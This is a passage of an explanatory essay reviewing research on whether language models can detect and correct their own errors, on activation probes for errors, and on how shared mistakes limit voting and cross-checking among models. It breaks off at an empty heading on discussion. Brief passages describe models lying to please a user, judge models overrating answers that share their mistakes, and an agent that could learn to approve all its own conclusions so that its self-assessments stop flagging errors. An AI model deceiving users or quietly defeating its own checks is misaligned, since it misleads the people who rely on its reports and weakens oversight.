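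Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, often review their work unprompted. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the reflections that eight of these models produced after reaching a first candidate answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of those reflections changed a wrong answer into a right one. The share would be small for any accurate model, since most of its first answers need no correction, but the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

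Models do correct their own errors earlier in the process. *FoE* (2026) classified how reasoning models dealt with these errors. Within the first solution, 67.1% of cases were true corrections, where the model found the error and fixed it. In later solutions, refusals to correct and what the paper calls "fake correction" became more common than true corrections. An adviser's reasoning before it settles on an answer may therefore be more useful than its review of that answer afterwards.

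In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to notice their errors or fail to fix them. Five models and a group of people chose which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics question, then saw their choice again and could change it. People's accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, went from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the others stayed level or fell slightly. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for newer GPT-5 models.

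The models had some indication of which answers were wrong, because they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But the changes often failed to produce the right answer. When the experimenters told each model whether its first answer was right, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, and GPT-4o 33%, the same rate as choosing at random among the three remaining options. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected only 17%. Most of the weaker models' benefit from this feedback came from leaving right answers alone.

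How an answer is presented may also affect whether a model catches its errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often overlook errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they are presented as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and recommends reviewing an answer in a fresh session. However, Tao and colleagues told the models that the first answer was another person's, and the models still gained almost nothing. A fresh session may help a model notice a mistake without giving it the knowledge to fix it.

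Tao and colleagues conclude that without outside information, rereading an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about what is right. That is true of an ideal reasoner, which would already have drawn every conclusion the question allows. Real models sometimes make calculation errors or overlook clues, and further reasoning about the same information can then help, as it did in Yang and colleagues' logic puzzles.

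*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that a model can recover from faulty reasoning when it can already reach a successful continuation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that, on medium-difficulty questions that required combining several facts, reflection helped when most of a model's sampled answers were wrong but often hurt when half or more were right.

Without an answer key, an actor can't distinguish an error the adviser could correct from one caused by missing knowledge. If the adviser miscounted the letters in a word, asking it to spell the word out may be enough to fix the error. But if it never learned a library function's new name, asking it to reconsider can only produce another guess.

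## Do models carry information about their errors that they do not report?

An adviser's reply is a small part of what the model computes. As the model writes `load_file`, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. These activations might differ between a correct name and a wrong one, even if both replies sound equally sure. People often describe such a difference by saying the model "knows" it is wrong, which can mean any of four separate claims.

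| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model contains information about its error | A probe can separate its wrong answers from its right ones |
| The model uses the information | Changing those activations changes what the model does next |
| The model can report the information | Its stated confidence, or its verdict on the answer, follows the information |
| The model can correct the error with it | The information helps the model replace wrong answers with right ones |

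Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A probe may detect a pattern that has no effect on the model's later computation, and a model that correctly rejects `load_file` may still be unable to suggest a better name.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Training a probe usually takes four steps:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong.
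2. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the answer.
3. Fit a classifier to some of the marked replies, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on the remaining replies.

The classifier is often a logistic regression, which estimates

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers prefer such a simple classifier because a more flexible one might work out the answer's correctness for itself.

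A probe can score well for the wrong reason. If a model makes more errors on obscure topics, for example, a probe can score well by recognising only those topics. Careful researchers therefore compare the probe with a simpler method, such as a classifier that sees only the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a rule based on length, and both probes did worse than the rule in all 20 runs.

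Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about a model's errors was concentrated at the words of its answer. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites one of their comparisons, in which a probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the same model whether its answer was true. Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which a model's activations encoded the right answer while the model consistently gave a wrong one. These results support the claim that models contain more information about their errors than they report, at least on the kind of question used to train the probe.

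### Errors planted in arithmetic problems

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe that detects an error can also predict the damage the error does. They used four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and ran one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model continued partly solved arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some copies of the problems, the researchers had replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as the result of 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3.

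A probe distinguished the altered copies from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training data. But it could not predict whether a planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53).

One reason is that the probe gave a warning for 96% to 100% of the altered problems, so the warning hardly distinguished harmful errors from harmless ones. The measurement is also imprecise, because an error counted as harmful only if the model solved the unaltered problem, and the models solved 13% to 31% of those.

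Goel and colleagues compared the probe with six outward signals, all calculated from token probabilities. Three measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens (the maximum spread, the average, and the spread early in the reply). The others were the lowest probability of any top-ranked token, the average gap in probability between the top two tokens, and the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. The best of the six detected planted errors with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The models without extended reasoning never hedged in their replies.

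The experimenters then used the probe's warnings to trigger three kinds of intervention. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems with planted errors:

| Response to a warning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one that looks least like an error to the probe | 4 | 1 |

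The paper's abstract describes rechecking as harmful too, but the detailed results for this model show no effect in either direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several next steps corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. These numbers are too small to show that any of the interventions is safe.

Redoing the previous step cut the share of problems with a warning to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy improved much less. So the pattern the probe detected probably did not directly cause the wrong answers.

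The planted errors are more like bad advice in an actor's context than like a model's own mistakes. They are also easier to detect than a wrong function name, because the problem contains everything needed to recalculate the step.

### A signal just after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied models' own mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The experimenters then showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct and what the right answer was.

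They read the activations at the line break right after the answer, mainly at layer 30 of 62. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations there can reflect the question and the answer but not the later instruction to check them. Any judgment a probe finds there must have formed before the model processed that instruction.

Kumaran and colleagues made three predictions, and all three held:

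| Prediction | AUROC of the comparison | AUROC of the predicted signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence helps predict the model's verdict on its answer | 0.668 (token probability alone) | 0.832 (with stated confidence) |
| Activations predict the verdict on wrong answers better than outward signals do | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Activations predict which changed answers will become right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

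The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only at 0.46 with correctness. Much of what the probe finds is therefore a verdict the model is about to report, which is often wrong.

Gemma's verdict would help an actor only a little. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time. With s = 0.98 and f = 0.68, the acceptance formula gives an 82% chance that an answer Gemma approves is right.

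Gemma does use the signal. Replacing the representation of the answer with an average over many answers almost completely removed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring them at the next position brought back none of it, although a probe could predict the verdict from there too. This is direct evidence that a model can contain information at a position without using it there.

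Correcting errors was harder. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after it reviewed its answers, a better result than Huang and colleagues found with older models. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, because Gemma was told not to reason in its first answer but often did in its second. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had rejected the original.

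The probe's AUROC of 0.614 is too low to reliably predict which changes will succeed. The AUROC was 0.679 for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. It reached 0.862 when Gemma labelled the logical relation between two sentences, but that task has only three possible labels, so a model that rejects one has two left to choose from.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced. On a subset of the questions, it approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, and 2% of unrelated ones. This is partly because Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly, so it could often identify a different answer as wrong.

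### Can an agent check only when it has made a mistake?

A climber who wanted to save time by double-checking her equipment only when she had made a mistake would have to be sensitive to mistakes she had failed to notice. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio uses this example to argue that people cannot normally respond only to accurate warnings. If warnings are usually right, the best available policy is to give up a belief whenever you get a credible warning.

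The puzzle assumes that an agent that is sensitive to its errors can draw on that sensitivity when it assesses its own reasoning. Agolli argues that this may not hold for AI agents. An artificial agent might use an internal signal to decide which conclusions to keep, while the process that assesses those conclusions has no access to the signal. The agent could then keep a conclusion while judging that the evidence does not justify it, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

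In Agolli's example, an agent has 1,000 conclusions, each of which has drawn a warning. The reasoning is sound for 100 of them and unsound for the other 900. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and scores nothing for withdrawing either. An internal signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. The agent's self-assessment can't use that signal, but it has some other evidence.

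| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep it only if the self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The signal is 19 times as likely to appear with a sound conclusion as with an unsound one, so it has the same effect as the check with s/f = 19 in the earlier examples. Selecting conclusions by this signal raises the share that are sound from 10% to 68%.

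The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but letting it veto conclusions lowers the score. It would reject 101 conclusions that the signal supports, and 57 of those are sound. Its overall reliability is a poor guide to these 101 cases because they are the ones on which the two processes disagree.

The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, the self-assessment rejects 101, of which 44 are unsound, and approves 39, of which 1 is unsound. Under the same scoring, if each check is perfect and deducts 0.2 points, reporting all 140 conclusions without checking scores 50, while checking only the 101 rejected ones scores 73.8. So an agent can come reasonably close to checking only when it has erred, even though neither process detects every error.

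Agolli also warns against training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent could achieve this by approving every conclusion it keeps, and its self-assessments would then no longer show which conclusions need checking.

Agolli's case requires a model that uses information about its errors that it cannot report. He acknowledges that no study has demonstrated this in an existing system. In addition, the available probes measure whether an answer is correct, but his argument is about whether the reasoning behind it is sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by unsound reasoning, or a false one by sound reasoning from misleading information.

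In the two experiments on arithmetic and trivia, Goel and colleagues found information that the models contained but did not report, though they did not show that the models used it to decide which answers to keep. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal that Gemma used, but the model's verdict reflected most of it.

Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved. Its activations predicted which answers it would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for outward signals. Information missing from the verdict may therefore have influenced the revision. However, this is the reverse of Agolli's case, in which the model kept answers it had rejected.

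### Errors that follow a strong association

The most serious evidence against a general error signal comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that a model can recall a falsehood in the same way as a fact. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and a model can use that association to say correctly that he taught there or wrongly that he was born there.

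The experimenters asked two open models to complete factual statements and then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction by more than the average for right answers, they classified a wrong answer as relying on a learned association. Otherwise, they treated it as a guess with little connection to the subject. They then tested how well different detectors separated each kind of error from right answers. These are some of the AUROCs:

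| Detector | LLaMA-3-8B, guesses | LLaMA-3-8B, associations | Mistral-7B, guesses | Mistral-7B, associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Averaging over all errors would hide this difference. Errors based on associations made up 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers overall, but nearly 30% of those about the most popular subjects. Users are therefore more likely to encounter these hard-to-detect errors when they ask about well-known things.

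Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on guesses, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on errors based on associations, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

An adviser could make the same kind of error with `load_file` if that name appears often in text about similar libraries. The probe that Tan and colleagues tested did better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.81, so a model's activations can still carry information about an error it repeats. The two experiments used different models and questions and defined the errors differently, and neither tested a current commercial model.

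### Does a probe work on questions without known answers?

Every probe described so far was trained on cases that the experimenters could label as right or wrong. If an actor can't verify an adviser's answer because nobody knows the correct one, nobody can use that answer to train or test a probe. The actor would have to rely on a probe trained on other questions, which might not transfer to this one.

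Some probes do transfer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used probes to decide when a model should abandon a mathematics problem. A probe trained on school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. A probe trained on olympiad problems transferred slightly less well to school problems, but still did better than the alternatives tested. Both sets are mathematics problems with definite answers, so the result does not show that the probe would work on, say, a medical forecast.

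Probes can transfer across less similar topics when a model reads statements written by someone else. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements comparing numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish translations, where they were 97% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier using only the wording reached 49% on the same test, so the probes must have used more than surface patterns. But a model may recognise a false translation because it has learned the right one, and it may have no such knowledge when it makes a confident error of its own.

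Other probes fail outside the questions they were trained on:

- Agolli notes that the probes Orgad and colleagues trained transferred poorly between question sets, and that token probabilities could account for most of the transfer they did achieve.
- In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets. On a fourth, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Probes trained on that fourth set reached 0.99.
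- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's probes beat that guess by 18.9 percentage points on familiar question sets and 15.2 on new ones. On new sets, Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than the guess on average.
- Kumaran and colleagues' probe for Gemma's verdict transferred from the sentence task to trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, but only 0.587 in the other direction. The probe for whether a correction would succeed was close to chance both ways.

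The choice of layer can also reverse a probe's results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar ones from the fourth layer onwards. On statements with "not" added, probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost every comparison backwards, while probes from the middle layers did well.

Training on several kinds of question helps. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three question sets and testing on another raised Mistral-7B's AUROC by 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions, compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred among five kinds of factual truth but missed lies told to please a user. Including every kind of example in training solved that problem. However, this solution requires labeled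 examples of the kind of error to be detected, which are not available for unverifiable questions.

Even when a probe transfers successfully, it is unclear what it detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Lu showing that a probe can transfer without tracking objective correctness, because it may track the model's own judgment instead. Judgment and correctness usually coincide on questions the model can answer, but they differ when the model is confidently wrong. An experimenter can check for this by training the probe on one kind of question and testing it on confident errors on another kind, using questions with known answers. Good results would make the probe more credible on unverifiable questions, but nobody could directly confirm its accuracy there.

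### In what sense is there "no internal error signal"?

Language models can carry information about their errors. Guesses often leave clear traces in a model's activations, and at least two models use such traces when they judge their own answers. However, no experiment described here has found a signal that reliably exposes errors based on strong associations, or one that works on every kind of question.

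An actor consulting a commercial adviser normally receives only the adviser's text, so it usually cannot probe the adviser itself. It could still run a probe on a second model that reads the answer, as Tan and colleagues did.

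## Does agreement between models show that an answer is right?

An actor that can't read an adviser's activations can still ask another adviser the same question and compare the answers. People do this too. In a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, 56% said they had based a major decision on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some now check one AI tool's output with another, as Woollacott reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (November 2026). The value of this check depends on how often the two tools are wrong about the same things.

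### Two models and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both are instead wrong on 15% of questions, each is wrong alone on 5%, since each is still wrong on 20% overall, and both are right on the remaining 75%.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
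|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 64/68 = 94% | 75/90 = 83% |

A single model is right 80% of the time, so agreement between the models with shared errors adds only 3 points.

In the acceptance formula, the second model is the check, and it accepts the first model's answer when it gives the same one. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so s/f is 4. If they share errors, it accepts 94% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, so s/f falls to 1.25.

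The models with shared errors also agree more often, on 90% of questions instead of 68%. An actor without an answer key sees only the agreement, so it could easily mistake the less informative pair for the more reliable one.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If both are wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 89% of the answers they agree on are right.

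### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet extended the independent case to larger groups in 1785. If each voter is more than 50% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is less than 50% likely to be right and their errors are still independent, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows. For example, when each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time in a group of three and only 25% in a group of eleven.

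Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. The last column of the next table shows a hypothetical case in which every model fails on the same 14.7% of questions and errors on the other questions are independent. Any two models are then both wrong on 15% of questions, as in the example above.

| Voters, each right 80% of the time | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors |
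|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 85.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 85.3% |

In this example, a unanimous answer becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. Eleven models all give the same answer on 57% of questions, and only 74% of those answers are right, because whenever all the models get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

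Real models rarely fail so uniformly, but Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that shared errors also leave a minimum error rate for majority voting under less extreme assumptions. They also analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four sets of yes-or-no screening decisions, using half of the items to predict how serious a committee's mistakes would be on the other half. The predictions had an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 when they assumed independent errors and 0.97 when they allowed for shared ones.

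A common shortcut converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the same formula as for correlated attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it to calculate that eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of votes at that correlation would be equivalent to only 3.3.

But Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine how a larger group performs. Suppose three models are each right half the time, with independent errors in every pair. Two such groups would have identical pairwise measurements but could differ in how often the majority is right. In one group, all three models are right on a quarter of the questions and only one is right on each of the rest, so the majority is right 25% of the time. In the other,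 all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are right on each of the rest, so the majority is right 75% of the time.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used existing results on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

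| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than random choice would produce, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

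More accurate models were more likely to share mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. On HELM, the regression estimates imply that two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that two models one standard deviation above average did so about 74% of the time. Sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added about 7, and a shared architecture added about 8.

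Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the yes-or-no example, the expected agreement is 0.68. The pair with independent errors scores 0, and the pair with shared errors scores (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that give an option 51% and 49% count as nearly alike, even though their final answers differ.

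Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the trend probably isn't just due to strong models' remaining mistakes being on harder questions. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and the benchmark would count it as a shared mistake.

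Both experiments also tested what happens when one model judges another's answers. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. In the experiment by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

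These models date from 2025 or earlier, but later results suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked from texts. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. Agreement between models and readers rose nearly as fast, but stopped at the level of agreement between two readers.

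*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation would exist even between perfect forecasters. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they have the same error, even if 30% was the best possible estimate. The human range also comes from other research, which may have used different kinds of questions.

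*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify why students were struggling in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the classification that two people had agreed on. Before discussing their differences, those two people had scored only about 0.59 with each other. The models tended to classify items in similar ways, but the human standard was itself uncertain.

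### An experiment with votes and no verifier

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes answers more accurate when the voters have no external check. They used five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers combined the answers in five ways:

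- Majority vote takes the most common answer.
- Highest confidence takes the answer with the highest stated confidence.
- Confidence weighting gives more weight to votes with higher stated confidence.
- Prediction weighting gives more weight to a vote if the model expects its answer to be popular.
- "Surprisingly popular" takes the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

The last method is meant for questions on which most people share a misconception. Suppose 80% of voters wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of voters to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. On average, voters predict that Philadelphia will get 92% of the votes, but it gets only 80%, so "not Philadelphia" is more popular than predicted and the method picks it. This works only if some voters know the answer and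 also expect the majority to be wrong.

The table gives the average percentage of right answers across the models when each model takes a vote among its own 25 answers. Com2Sense, a set of questions about whether an everyday scenario makes sense, has results for only four models.

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam (35 questions) | BoolQ, factual (100) | Com2Sense (100) | Forecasts (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
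| Single answers | 19.7 | 72.0 | 63.7 | 50.7 |
| Majority vote | 18.9 | 73.6 | 46.4 | 50.1 |
| Highest confidence | 15.6 | 71.8 | 48.1 | 52.5 |
| Confidence weighting | 15.6 | 73.8 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| Prediction weighting | 18.8 | 71.9 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| Surprisingly popular | 19.3 | 74.0 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

No method improved on single answers across all four sets, even with the five models' votes pooled to give 125 per question. Weighting votes by confidence helped little because the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. They were much better at predicting how other models would vote.

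Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was right, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. The researchers infer that models share biases as well as knowledge. Cohen's kappa already adjusts for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have responded to something in the strings. They may simply have chosen a letter that appeared in the string, which would be little evidence that they share mistakes on real questions.

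They conclude that, without a verifier, "additional samples merely reinforce shared misconceptions". Their results support the narrower claim that these methods gave no dependable benefit on these questions.

With 100 questions, the results are too uncertain to rule out a useful gain from voting. For GPT-oss-20B on BoolQ, voting raised accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the 95% interval for the vote runs from 72% to 88%. The forecasting questions, which the paper treats as its clearest test, cannot show the effect of shared errors, because the models were right about half the time and a vote among independent voters guessing at random would also be right half the time.

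The way questions were selected is another likely cause of accuracy far below 50% on the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmark was built from questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly, so it contains many that fool models in the same way. This makes it useful for finding shared mistakes but a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

The Com2Sense results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. GPT-oss-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 41% of questions. Both figures can be true only if the model was right in at least 40% of its attempts, on average, on the questions where its majority was wrong. Votes that close should often change when the model answers again, yet the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of cases when the experimenters repeated this benchmark with a different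 amount of randomness. The program excluded unreadable answers from the count and resolved ties as "false", which may explain the discrepancy.

The paper also contradicts itself about the "surprisingly popular" method. The main text reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the method's choice was right 80% of the time, but an appendix says the method "yields large gains" on the same questions. The table above shows no gain, so the appendix appears to be wrong. Taking the opposite of the models' single answers would have done just as well, so the 80% figure doesn't show a failure specific to this method.

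None of the five models was a leading commercial one. The yes-or-no format matters even more, because with only one possible wrong answer, models that are wrong always agree with each other. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless describe this format as the most favourable setting for voting.

### Why does voting help in mathematics?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that combining answers helps in mathematics, but they attribute this to verifiers that filter out wrong answers. This explains why repeated sampling works when a verifier checks the answers, but majority voting doesn't use a verifier. Researchers need an answer key only to score the winning answer afterwards. *Model Capability Dominates* describes majority voting as the standard approach in competition mathematics, where entrants have no answer key.

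A vote can find right answers without help. In the paper's own figures for the MATH benchmark, the most common of 200 answers was right for 74% to 96% of problems, depending on the model.

The most common answer can be right even when most attempts are wrong, if the errors are scattered. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that sound solutions converge on one answer, while faulty ones can end almost anywhere. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts. If the other 70% are spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, each gets 5%, and the right answer is the most common. But if the question allows only yes or no, all 70% give the same wrong answer, and that answer is the most common.

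*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some evidence for this from repeated answers by three GPT-4.1 models. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer was 0.31 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, it was 0.20 to 0.38. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. The two benchmarks also differ in subject, so the number of possible answers may not fully explain the difference in correlation.

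Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. The high share on MATH does not necessarily contradict the explanation above, because the figures cover only problems where the vote had failed, which are the ones where wrong answers are most likely to cluster.

To test the effect of answer format, Chen gave models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the four options. With the options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the 79. Open answers therefore have a drawback too, because they remove lucky guesses. When dozens of models choose among only four options, at least one will almost certainly pick the right one by chance. The experiment measured whether any model was right, while the result of a vote also depends on whether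 the wrong answers match.

Some agreements therefore give an actor better evidence than others. If two advisers report that a library renamed its function to `load_file`, they may have made the same natural guess. If both report `ingest_stream_v2`, coincidence is much less likely, and they probably learned the name from a source. That source could still be wrong or describe a different library.

### Is a vote better than the best model?

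An actor with several advisers could rely on the best one alone. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, and compared each group's majority vote with its most accurate member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than that member on a hard set of multiple-choice questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mixture.

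Models can agree on a wrong answer because they share errors, but weaker models can also outvote a strong one when their errors are independent. If three models with independent errors are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right only 89% of the time.

Using different models helped when their accuracy was similar. Chen compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best single model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 in the single-model group, and the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. On MATH problems, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

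In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Unequal quality is less likely to explain the majority's lower accuracy here, since 15 independent voters who were each right only 70% of the time would have a majority accuracy of 95%. In both comparisons, however, the researchers identified the best model from its results on the test questions. An actor has to choose its adviser beforehand, and a vote offers some protection against choosing badly.

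Chen also derives an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. The limit is 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In a larger group of 67 models, all were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, so the limit is about 95%. Estimating β from the correlations between pairs of models gave 2.1%, less than half the measured 5.2%.

Some of those 17 shared failures may be grading errors. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, although reasoning models have scored above 95% on MATH-500 since early 2025, so the automatic grader probably rejected some right answers because of how they were written.

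### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

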